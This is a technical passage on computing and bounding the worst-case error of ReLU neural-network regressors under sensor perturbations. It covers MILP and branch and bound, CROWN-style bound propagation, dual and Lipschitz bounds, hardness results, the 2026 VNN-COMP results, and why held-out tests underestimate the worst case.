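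The triangle relaxation is exact at a = L and a = U. Its error is largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −UL / (U − L). This maximum error is 0.1 for limits of −0.2 and 0.2, and 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1.

For the worked network with the tighter limits, the caps are h1 ≤ 0.5 a1 + 0.1 and h2 ≤ 0.5 a2 + 0.1. The output therefore satisfies

2 h1 + h2 ≤ a1 + 0.5 a2 + 0.3 = 1.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 − 0.2

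The right-hand side is largest at (0.6, 0.4), where it equals 0.5. This improves on the 0.6 from interval arithmetic, because the linear program uses the same x for both neurons. With limits of −1 and 1, the same calculation gives 1.7.

The relaxation is exact when the objective pushes every h downwards, because the lower sides of the triangle are the ReLU itself. Minimising the example network's output therefore gives the exact value, 0, immediately, and only the maximum needs further work.

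### Branch and bound

To close the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, the solver picks a neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with that neuron off and one with it on. Fixing the state makes the neuron linear and restricts the inputs to those that produce that state. The solver then relaxes the remaining neurons and computes a new upper bound for each subproblem.

The solver also keeps track of the incumbent, the highest output that any actual input has produced so far. In the worked example, the relaxation peaked at (0.6, 0.4), where the network outputs 0.4, so the incumbent starts at 0.4. The solver discards any subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than the incumbent, because that subproblem can't contain a higher output.

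Splitting on neuron 1, the one that computes h1, leads to these bounds:

| Subproblem | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons relaxed (the root) | 0.5 | split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 0.2 | discard |
| Neuron 1 on | 0.5 | split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.4 | discard |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 0.4 | discard |

With neuron 1 off, only h2 contributes to the output, and it is at most 0.2. With neuron 1 on, the bound stays at 0.5 because the slack in the root relaxation came from neuron 2. At (0.6, 0.4), the relaxation gave h1 its true value of 0.2 but set h2 to 0.1 instead of 0. Fixing neuron 2 as on or off removes that slack, and the maximum is exactly 0.4 in both remaining cases. The largest output is therefore 0.4 and the smallest is 0. With a reference value of 0.05, E is 0.35, which matches the direct calculation.

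Splitting on neuron 2 first would have finished the search after three linear programs instead of five, because both branches give 0.4. Solvers normally split on a variable whose relaxed value is not a whole number, which here would be r2 (0.5) rather than r1 (1). In larger problems, the choice is rarely this obvious, and the order of splitting can greatly change the size of the search.

Loose limits make the search longer. With limits of −1 and 1, the bound for the case where neuron 1 is off is 0.6 instead of 0.2. This bound exceeds the incumbent, so the solver must split a case it could otherwise have discarded. It still finds 0.4, but only after checking all four on-off patterns.

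Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Once the limits were computed, their solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per image. With limits computed over all possible images instead of the perturbation box, it took 56 seconds. Replacing L and U with a single M on both sides raised the solving time to 133 seconds, and the solver timed out after 20 minutes on 3 percent of the images. The total time in that last test was about 4,600 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 originally, and most of the increase came from computing the limits.

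### Stopping early

Throughout the search, every input in the box either lies in a remaining subproblem or has an objective value no larger than the incumbent. The largest value among the remaining subproblems' upper bounds and the incumbent is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum. The difference between this bound and the incumbent is the optimality gap. Solvers often express it as a percentage of the incumbent, and by this measure the gap at the root of the worked example is 25 percent.

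A solver stopped at the root would have proved that the output is at most 0.5 and hence that E is at most 0.45. It would also have found an input with an error of 0.35.

The incumbent and the bound are easy to confuse because solvers usually report the incumbent as the "objective value" and list the bound separately. After a timeout, the incumbent is only the worst error found so far, so it should not be called the worst case. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore state their guarantee assuming a zero optimality gap. Small nonzero gaps come from solver tolerances and can be handled by reporting the bound.

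Given a tolerance, the search can often stop much sooner. In the worked network, the root bound proves that the error never exceeds 0.5, and the incumbent refutes a limit of 0.3. Only tolerances from 0.35 up to 0.45 require any splitting. Finding E always requires closing the gap, which is one reason exact optimisation can take more computation than a yes-or-no check.

Strong and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, to run branch and bound over on-off states, as MILP solvers do. Marabou solves a relaxed linear problem at each step, and when the solution violates a ReLU, it either adjusts the solution or splits on that neuron. In their tests, Marabou was faster than MIPVerify, the MILP program by Tjeng and colleagues, on some problems and slower on others.

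### Stable neurons

A neuron whose lower limit is at least 0 is on throughout the box, so h = a, and one whose upper limit is at most 0 is off throughout, so h = 0. Both kinds are stable and need neither a binary variable nor a triangle relaxation.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on where the box lies. Both neurons of the worked network are exactly at zero when x0 is (0.5, 0.5), so even a tiny perturbation can switch them. If x0 is (0.8, 0.5) instead and the limit on each input is still 0.1, both a1 and a2 lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Both neurons are then stably on, so the network is linear over the box, and the simple rule for linear networks gives a largest output of 1.3. A smaller box also tends to make more neurons stable, because fewer of the boundaries between on and off pass through it.

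Tjeng and colleagues counted the neurons that they could not prove stable in several digit classifiers, averaged over the test images, for a limit of 0.1 on each pixel:

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
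| Small convolutional, linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |

The total number of ReLUs predicts running time poorly. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, although both had about the same number of unstable neurons. Training also affects running time greatly. The small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but their running times differ by a factor of almost 40.

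These times do not carry over directly to regressors. Except on the 500-neuron network, the solver saved work by ruling out digits that could never become the top answer, and a regressor has no labels to rule out. All these networks had also been trained for robustness, and many regressors have not.

### Tightening the limits

Better limits can turn an apparently unstable neuron into a stable one. Suppose the worked network had a further neuron with the input h1 + h2 − 0.35. Interval arithmetic allows h1 + h2 to reach 0.4, so the neuron's upper limit is 0.05 and it seems to need a binary variable. Maximising h1 + h2 over the triangle relaxation gives only 0.3. The upper limit falls to −0.05, which proves that the neuron is always off. (The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 0.2.)

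This method solves up to two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, which can take a long time in a large network. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first, and use linear programming only for neurons that interval arithmetic can't show to be always active or always inactive. They stop as soon as either bound determines the sign of the neuron's input. In their digit experiment, skipping the interval step increased the time spent computing bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image and did not change the number of search steps.

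Azimian and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables in another way. They monitor each neuron during training, then fix r at 1 for neurons that were always on and at 0 for those that always output zero. This is quick, but it doesn't prove that the fixed values are correct, because a neuron that kept the same state for every training example may still change state somewhere in a perturbation box.

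Fixing the variable then excludes the inputs that verification is supposed to find. Suppose x1 never exceeded x2 in the example network's training data. Neuron 1 would have been off for every training input, and fixing r1 at 0 would restrict the search to inputs with x1 ≤ x2. The largest output for those inputs is 0.2, so the solver would report a worst-case error of 0.15, less than half the true value of 0.35.

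The risk may be small in the grid study, where the boxes are narrow and most neurons should not switch inside them. It is also easy to remove by using interval arithmetic or a linear program to check whether each of these neurons is stable over the box, and keeping the binary variables of any that fail. Azimian and colleagues describe no such check. Without one, their maxima are strictly errors that the network can reach, and therefore lower bounds on E rather than guaranteed upper bounds.

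### How the cost grows

With k unstable neurons there are 2^k on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver examines them all. Azimian and colleagues state that the amount of computation is proportional to S × 2^(KN), for S operating conditions and a network with K hidden layers of N neurons. Their smaller network has 60 neurons, so the worst case is 2^60 patterns for each one-sided problem.

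The solver can examine far fewer search nodes than there are conceivable activation patterns. The small convolutional network with 121 unstable neurons has 2^121 such patterns, more than 10^36, but the solver of Tjeng and colleagues examined an average of 1.9 nodes per image and needed no branching for more than half the images. That network had been trained to have a tight relaxation, so it is close to the best case. On their largest network, which had 107,496 ReLUs, the solver reached the 20-minute limit for only 0.31 percent of images.

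The number of activation patterns that can occur also depends on the number of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off across a straight line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Sixty lines divide a plane into at most 1,831 regions, so a network with two inputs and 60 hidden neurons has at most 1,831 patterns. With 60 or more inputs, all 2^60 patterns can occur.

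### Why no shortcut is likely

ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them, E is easy to find, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the other standard verification questions also become linear programs. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Soltanalian's construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows why in a form very close to the worst-case error problem.

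The construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "p or not q or s". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Soltanalian turns the formula into a network with one hidden layer, one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and four ReLUs for each clause.

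Each clause uses four ReLUs. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output if their term is true and 0 if it is false. The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one term is true, so the clause adds 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because rounding them to the nearest whole number never lowers the output. The largest output over the box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. If a solver finds that this maximum is m/3, where m is the number of clauses, the formula has a solution.

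Here each component of the nominal input is 0.5, and so is each perturbation limit. If the reference value is below every possible network output, E directly measures the maximum output, so a fast method for finding E exactly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Soltanalian tested the identity on 18 random formulas, using networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs, and the MILP optimum matched it to within rounding error.

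The difficulty of verifying such networks does not depend on precisely chosen weights. Soltanalian shows that even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network of this kind, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems. This does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues suggest that many are not.

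*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Such an approximation would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a tiny positive one, which is already hard. A relaxation can still give a useful bound on a particular network.

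### Few inputs, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many regressors have only a handful of sensors, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and n hidden neurons, one can list the linear regions and solve a linear program in each. This takes time of about n^((ℓ−1)d), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network's description. The exponent grows with d, so with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer, each extra input can multiply the work by 1,000.

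A better algorithm would confine d to a separate factor, such as 2^d, and keep the exponent of n independent of d. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. They convert the problem of finding a clique, a set of k mutually connected points in a network, into a verification problem whose input dimension grows only in proportion to k. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer. Such an algorithm for verification would also give one for finding cliques, which most complexity theorists consider impossible. Adding layers makes verification harder still, enough to make it NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed.

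Froese and colleagues also derived the sharper result that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do essentially better than a running time with an exponent proportional to d, so listing the regions would be close to optimal. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, also computer-checked. The hypothesis therefore no longer supports any time bound that rests on it, including the one that made listing the regions essentially optimal. That bound may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), but it now needs a different proof.

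The other hardness results survive the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. NP-hardness depends on P differing from NP, which remains open. W[1]-hardness describes how one problem converts into another, and the refutation doesn't affect those conversions. The belief that finding cliques has no fixed-parameter algorithm is a separate assumption. The hypothesis would have implied it, so the refutation removes one reason for the belief without showing that it is wrong.

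The refutation also does not make existing solvers faster. According to Computational Complexity, the new 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because converting them to 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input anywhere near that size.

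## Guaranteed bounds for larger networks

To prove that the error stays within some limit, it is enough to find an upper bound on E that doesn't exceed that limit. The triangle relaxation provides such a bound, but it needs a linear-programming solver. Linear bound propagation computes comparable bounds using only matrix multiplications. Its best-known version is CROWN, the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026.

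### Two lines per neuron

Let a be the input to an unstable ReLU with proved limits L < 0 < U, and let h = max(0, a). Two straight lines enclose the output:

α a ≤ h ≤ U (a − L) / (U − L)

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It never rises above the ReLU, because α a is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle. CROWN doesn't need the solver because it keeps only one lower line at a time.

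A simple rule minimises the area between the lines by setting α to 1 if U is larger than −L and to 0 otherwise. A stable neuron doesn't need α, because its output is exactly a or exactly 0. Similar pairs of lines enclose smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, which a MILP can't represent exactly.

### Substituting backwards

To bound the output from above, CROWN starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values h. It replaces each h that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each h that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the neurons' inputs a. Each a is in turn a weighted sum of values from the layer before, so the same step applies again, until only the network's inputs remain:

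f(x) ≤ c1 x1 + … + cn xn + d, for every x in the box

The earlier rule for linear networks gives the largest value of the right-hand side over the box:

u = (its value at x0) + the sum over j of |c_j| eps_j

If every input has the same limit eps, the second term is eps times the 1-norm of c, which is the sum of the absolute values of c's entries.

For the worked network, f(x) = 2 max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), both upper lines are 0.5 a + 0.1, and substitution gives the same linear bound as before:

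f(x) ≤ 1.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 − 0.2

At the centre of the box, (0.5, 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.3. The 1-norm of the coefficients is 2 and eps is 0.1, so u = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the same bound that the linear program gave. For the minimum, lower lines with slope 0 give exactly 0, so E is again at most 0.45.

Interval arithmetic uses the same closed form but applies it to each layer separately. This is fast but does not account for which inputs the neurons share. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, write interval arithmetic in terms of the centre and half-width of each range and use it on a graphics processor (GPU) to bound a power-market calculation for a grid with 8,316 nodes.

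Backward substitution keeps that information. Take the extra neuron considered earlier, with the input h1 + h2 − 0.35, which interval arithmetic could not prove stable. Replacing h1 and h2 with their upper lines gives

h1 + h2 − 0.35 ≤ x1 − 0.65

The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 0.6, the upper limit is −0.05. The neuron is therefore always off, which previously took a linear program to prove.

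CROWN needs limits for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines, so it runs a backward pass for each layer in turn. For ℓ layers of equal width, this takes roughly ℓ²/2 matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. The 2M one-sided problems, an upper and a lower bound for each of the M outputs, can also run in one batch.

### Optimising the slopes

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. The first two-neuron network shows this:

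f(x) = 0.5 + 2 max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − max(0, x1 − x2)

If each network input can vary by up to 0.1 around (0.6, 0.5), the input to each neuron lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the upper bound on the output depends on that neuron's lower line. The bound is 1.1 − 0.1α, where α is the slope of that line. Setting α to 1 gives 1.0, the true maximum.

The lower bound on the output depends on the first neuron's slope instead. It rises from 0.2 at a slope of 0 to 0.275 at 0.375, then falls to 0.15 at 1. The area rule chooses 1 for this neuron too, which is the worst possible choice. With the unperturbed output, 0.6, as the reference value, the results are:

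| Lower slopes | Proved output range | Upper bound on E |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Both 1 (the area rule) | 0.15 to 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.375 for the minimum, 1 for the maximum | 0.275 to 1.0 | 0.4 |

The last row gives the exact value of E, although the true minimum output is 0.3 rather than 0.275.

Slope optimisation, or α-CROWN, searches for such values automatically. Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Fast and Complete*. It treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient descent, much as training improves weights (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*). The search can stop at any point, because every set of slopes it tries gives a valid bound. It can also tighten the limits on neurons in earlier layers, which shrinks their triangles and can make the final bound better than the one a linear program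 would give with the original limits.

Choosing better slopes can't improve the upper bound of 0.5 for the worked network. Both of its neurons have positive weights, so only their upper lines affect the bound, and the slopes of those lines are fixed.

### Splitting neurons with multipliers

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack. In the worked network, splitting on neuron 2 gives the exact maximum of 0.4, as before, but substitution now bounds each case without a solver.

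Usually a split also requires the method to use the fact that each case covers only part of the box. In the other network, suppose that the second neuron is off, which means x1 ≤ x2. Its term disappears from the bound, leaving

f(x) ≤ 1.5 (x1 + x2) − 0.85

Over the whole box this reaches 1.1, more than the bound of 1.0 proved before the split. The maximum is at (0.7, 0.6), where x1 is greater than x2, so that input doesn't belong to this case.

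β-CROWN brings the condition in through a multiplier β, which can't be negative. Where x1 ≤ x2, the quantity −β (x1 − x2) is zero or positive, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid. With β = 1.5, x1 cancels:

f(x) ≤ 3 x2 − 0.85

Since x2 is at most 0.6, the bound is now 0.95. The network reaches a higher output, 1.0, elsewhere in the box, so the search can discard this case. The true maximum here is 0.9, and the remaining gap of 0.05 comes from the first neuron's upper line.

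Each split adds one multiplier, and gradient descent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes. A GPU can process many cases at once. The method is complete, as Giraud and colleagues note, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

Verifiers can also combine these methods with the exact encoding. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with neuron limits computed by α-CROWN.

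### The dual view

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, reach similar bounds by a different route. They drop the equations that connect the layers and charge a price for violating each one. In the worked network, the equations are a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = x1 + x2 − 1. With prices λ1 and λ2, the problem is to maximise

2 max(0, a1) + max(0, a2) + λ1 (x1 − x2 − a1) + λ2 (x1 + x2 − 1 − a2)

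Here a1, a2 and x can vary independently within their limits. When a1 and a2 are the values the network computes from x, both equations hold, so the added terms are zero and the objective equals the network's output. The maximum of the relaxed problem is therefore an upper bound on the network's output for any λ1 and λ2, including negative values.

Independence makes the maximum easy to compute, because each neuron becomes a problem in one variable. Three choices of prices give these bounds:

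| λ1 | λ2 | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | From the inputs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Setting the multipliers to zero gives the same bound as interval arithmetic. Setting them to 1 and 0.5, the coefficients of a1 and a2 that CROWN obtained by substitution, gives the same bound as CROWN. The third choice gives a valid bound, but it is too loose to be useful.

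Finding the best Lagrange multipliers is an unconstrained convex problem, and stopping the search at any point still gives a valid bound. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the optimum of the standard linear-programming relaxation. So no choice of multipliers can bring the worked network's bound below 0.5 with the same neuron limits. The method also works for other activation functions, because it only has to maximise over one neuron at a time.

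### Lipschitz bounds

A simpler guarantee uses only a Lipschitz constant K, which is a limit on the network's steepest slope. For distances in the infinity norm, K must be at least as large as the 1-norm of the gradient everywhere in the box. The output deviation D then satisfies

D ≤ eps × the maximum over x in the box of ‖∇f(x)‖1

When sensor limits differ, the bound becomes the maximum of the sum over j of |∂f/∂x_j| eps_j. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, derive the bound for sensors that share a single limit and note that it applies to ReLU networks, even though the slopes of these networks change abruptly at region boundaries.

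In the worked network, the gradient is (3, −1) when both neurons are on, (2, −2) when only the first is on, (1, 1) when only the second is on, and zero when both are off. The largest 1-norm among these is 4, the constant used earlier. The resulting bound of 0.4 on D is exact. Adding the nominal error of 0.05 gives E ≤ 0.45, which matches CROWN's bound.

The Lipschitz bound is looser if the nominal input is (0.4, 0.5). Both neurons are then off at the centre of the box, and the network becomes steep only near the edge. The bound is still 0.4, because it applies the steepest slope to the whole distance from the centre, but the true deviation is 0.2 and CROWN gives 0.25. The Lipschitz bound is also loose for a function that rises and falls repeatedly. A zigzag between 0 and 0.1 with slopes of 4 and −4 never deviates by more than 0.1, but its Lipschitz bound at eps = 0.1 is 0.4. The bound is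 tight when the steepest slope persists in one direction from the centre to a corner.

The steepest slope is hard to compute exactly in a large network, and a quick estimate loosens the bound further. The simplest method multiplies together a norm for each layer. In the worked network, this norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into a neuron, which is 2 in the hidden layer and 3 in the output layer. Their product is 6, so the bound on D rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the estimate were 50% too high at each of ten layers, the product would be about 58 times too large. Sharifi and Fazlyab describe semidefinite programming as more accurate but feasible only for moderately sized networks, and develop a faster method that uses bounds on the slopes within the input region.

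To bound the output deviation over a box, multiply a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance by the distance from the box's centre to a corner. With 100 inputs that can each change by up to eps, that distance is 10 eps. The resulting bound is ten times too large for an output that depends on only one input.

For smooth activations, Sharifi and Fazlyab replace the steepest slope with the gradient at the centre of the box plus a bound on how fast the gradient changes. This gives a tighter bound when the box is small enough. They split larger boxes and bound each piece. Splitting also works for ReLU networks and is most practical when there are few inputs. Cutting the box in the worked example in half at x1 = 0.5 lowers CROWN's upper bound on the output from 0.5 to about 0.467.

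### Turning yes-or-no answers into a maximum

Most verifiers take a threshold and report whether the network can exceed it. Giraud and colleagues turn α,β-CROWN into a maximiser by bisection, also called binary search. Each query tests the midpoint, τ, of the current range for the worst case:

- If the verifier proves that the error never exceeds τ, the upper limit drops to τ.
- If it finds a counterexample, the lower limit rises to the error at that input, which may be well above τ.
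- If it runs out of time, the lower limit rises to τ anyway, so that the search can move on to higher thresholds, which are usually easier to prove.

The last rule keeps the upper limit valid, but the lower limit is no longer proved. The worked network, where E is 0.35, shows the effect. Suppose the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.45, and the first query, at 0.225, returns the counterexample (0.6, 0.4) with its error of 0.35:

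| After query | Range with no timeout | Range if query 2 times out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.375 | 0.40 to 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.35 to 0.3625 | 0.40 to 0.4125 |

The final range in the right-hand column looks precise but doesn't contain E, although its upper limit is still a verified bound. Separately recording the largest error at any counterexample, here 0.35, also gives a valid lower bound. The gap between 0.35 and 0.4125 is the remaining uncertainty about E.

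The starting upper limit also needs to be proven, because if every query times out, the search returns that limit as its guaranteed bound. One pass of CROWN or interval arithmetic gives a proven limit.

Separate searches for the 7,776 one-sided problems of the larger grid, at ten queries each, would take 77,760 queries for one operating condition. A single search can often replace them. The standard input format for verifiers allows conditions joined by "or", so one query can check whether any output is more than τ above or below its reference value. This tests the infinity-norm error directly, although each query is harder to solve.

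### The 2026 competition

The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, compared thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks, each a set of related queries, that at least half the participants voted for. Six other benchmarks formed an extended track. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080.

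| Place | Tool | Regular-track score (out of 2,400) | Queries solved (out of 3,373) | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

The first three places were the same in the extended track. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, with NeuralSAT second among seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

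Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new tool written by AI, over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming with branch and bound on a GPU. It came within 3 percent of the winner's score and had no penalised answers in the regular track.

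That record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the program is sound. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, although it had ten penalised answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

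Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for every tool to produce machine-checkable proofs.

The scores also reflect tuning, because teams supply their own settings. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version that it recommends only for reproducing the results. An engineer with a new regressor may not get the same performance from the standard version.

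### Results on regression benchmarks

Six of the regular benchmarks test numerical outputs. The table gives the number of queries that each of the top four tools solved, whether by proof or by counterexample:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins remaining useful life | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
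| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |

The Collins benchmark is the closest to the problem of sensor error. Collins Aerospace supplied three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. They take sensor readings over a window of time and estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when needed instead of on a fixed schedule, but an overestimate could leave a worn part in service.

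The queries cover three kinds of property. Robustness queries perturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent around a point from the test data and limit the resulting change in the estimate. Monotonicity queries shift inputs by 5 to 20 percent and check that the estimate moves in the right direction. "If-then" queries require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

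Seven tools solved all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The leading tools often took about a second per query, although the time limits averaged almost six minutes. Two other tools each did only one of these tasks well, so neither could replace the other. CORA, which encloses the set of possible outputs, proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. SobolBox, which searches by sampling and optimisation, found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one of the true properties.

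These results show that verification is practical for a regressor with hundreds of inputs, at least when few of them vary. A perturbation box for sensor error normally lets every input vary, which can make more neurons unstable. The robustness queries also use fixed thresholds, so a tool can solve them all without finding the worst-case error. Finding that error would take a binary search over thresholds, and the hardest queries would be those with thresholds close to E.

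LinearizeNN compares a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a linear approximation, whose value changes with the input. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the network's output stays within a margin of that approximation. The network passes its inputs through to its output so that a verifier can bound the difference directly. Nine tools solved all 60 queries.

The same benchmark shows how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 14 of the 59 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 59. On NN4Sys, a set of networks for tasks such as predicting where a database stores a record, SuperSimple proved 26 of 194. Part of the difference between the tools may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

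In TLL Verify Bench, tools must determine whether a network's single output can cross a randomly chosen number, which is also the question in each one-sided problem. The networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every query. The cGAN benchmark's networks have five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. They generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture, and each query limits the difference between the two distances. SobolBox received two penalties on this benchmark. Its "proofs" rely on the largest and smallest outputs it has found, so they can fail when it misses an extreme.

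The ml4acopf benchmark was harder for most tools. Its networks predict the cheapest safe settings for a power grid, then calculate how much those settings violate the grid's physical and operating limits. The calculation includes sines, cosines and products as well as ReLUs, so an ordinary MILP can't represent it exactly. α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and found six violations. The benchmark's designers had chosen the perturbations and thresholds so that a simple gradient-based search found no violation in any query.

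## Why held-out tests underestimate the worst case

Held-out tests are an even weaker check than the gradient-based search that missed the six ml4acopf violations, because nobody chooses the test inputs to make the error large. Their results can fall far below E because averages hide the largest errors, a test set contains few of the perturbations that the sensor limits permit, and random perturbations rarely move every input in the direction that most increases the error.

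### Averages and extremes

The worked network from earlier sections shows how much an average can hide:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The nominal input is (0.5, 0.5), each input may be off by up to 0.1, the reference value is 0.05, and E is 0.35. If the two input errors are independent and uniformly distributed within these limits, the mean absolute output error is about 0.084, less than a quarter of E.

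An airline might reasonably use average error to compare two fuel gauges over a year of flights, but that average gives a crew little assurance about the reading on a particular flight.

### One perturbation per test case

A held-out case usually contains one reading from each sensor, including the sensor's error at that moment. A test set of 1,000 cases checks only one point in each of 1,000 perturbation boxes. If the inputs come from a simulation with exact measurements, every test input lies at the centre of its box, and the test includes no sensor error. For the network in the worked example, such a test gives an error of 0.05, one seventh of E.

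Developers can add simulated sensor errors to each test input, but large output errors may occupy very little of the box. In the worked network, the inputs whose output is within t of the maximum of 0.4 form a small four-sided region at the corner (0.6, 0.4). For t up to 0.2, this region covers about 4.69 t² of the box, so halving the distance to the maximum leaves a quarter of the area:

| Output above | Share of the box | Random inputs for a 95% chance of finding one |
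|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.8% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 63 |
| 0.35 | 1.2% | 255 |
| 0.39 | 0.05% | 6,390 |

These numbers are manageable because the worked network has only two inputs. Random errors have a 1.2 percent chance of raising its output above 0.35, which corresponds to seven eighths of its largest possible rise. For a linear model with ten equal weights, the chance of reaching the same fraction is about one in 400 million.

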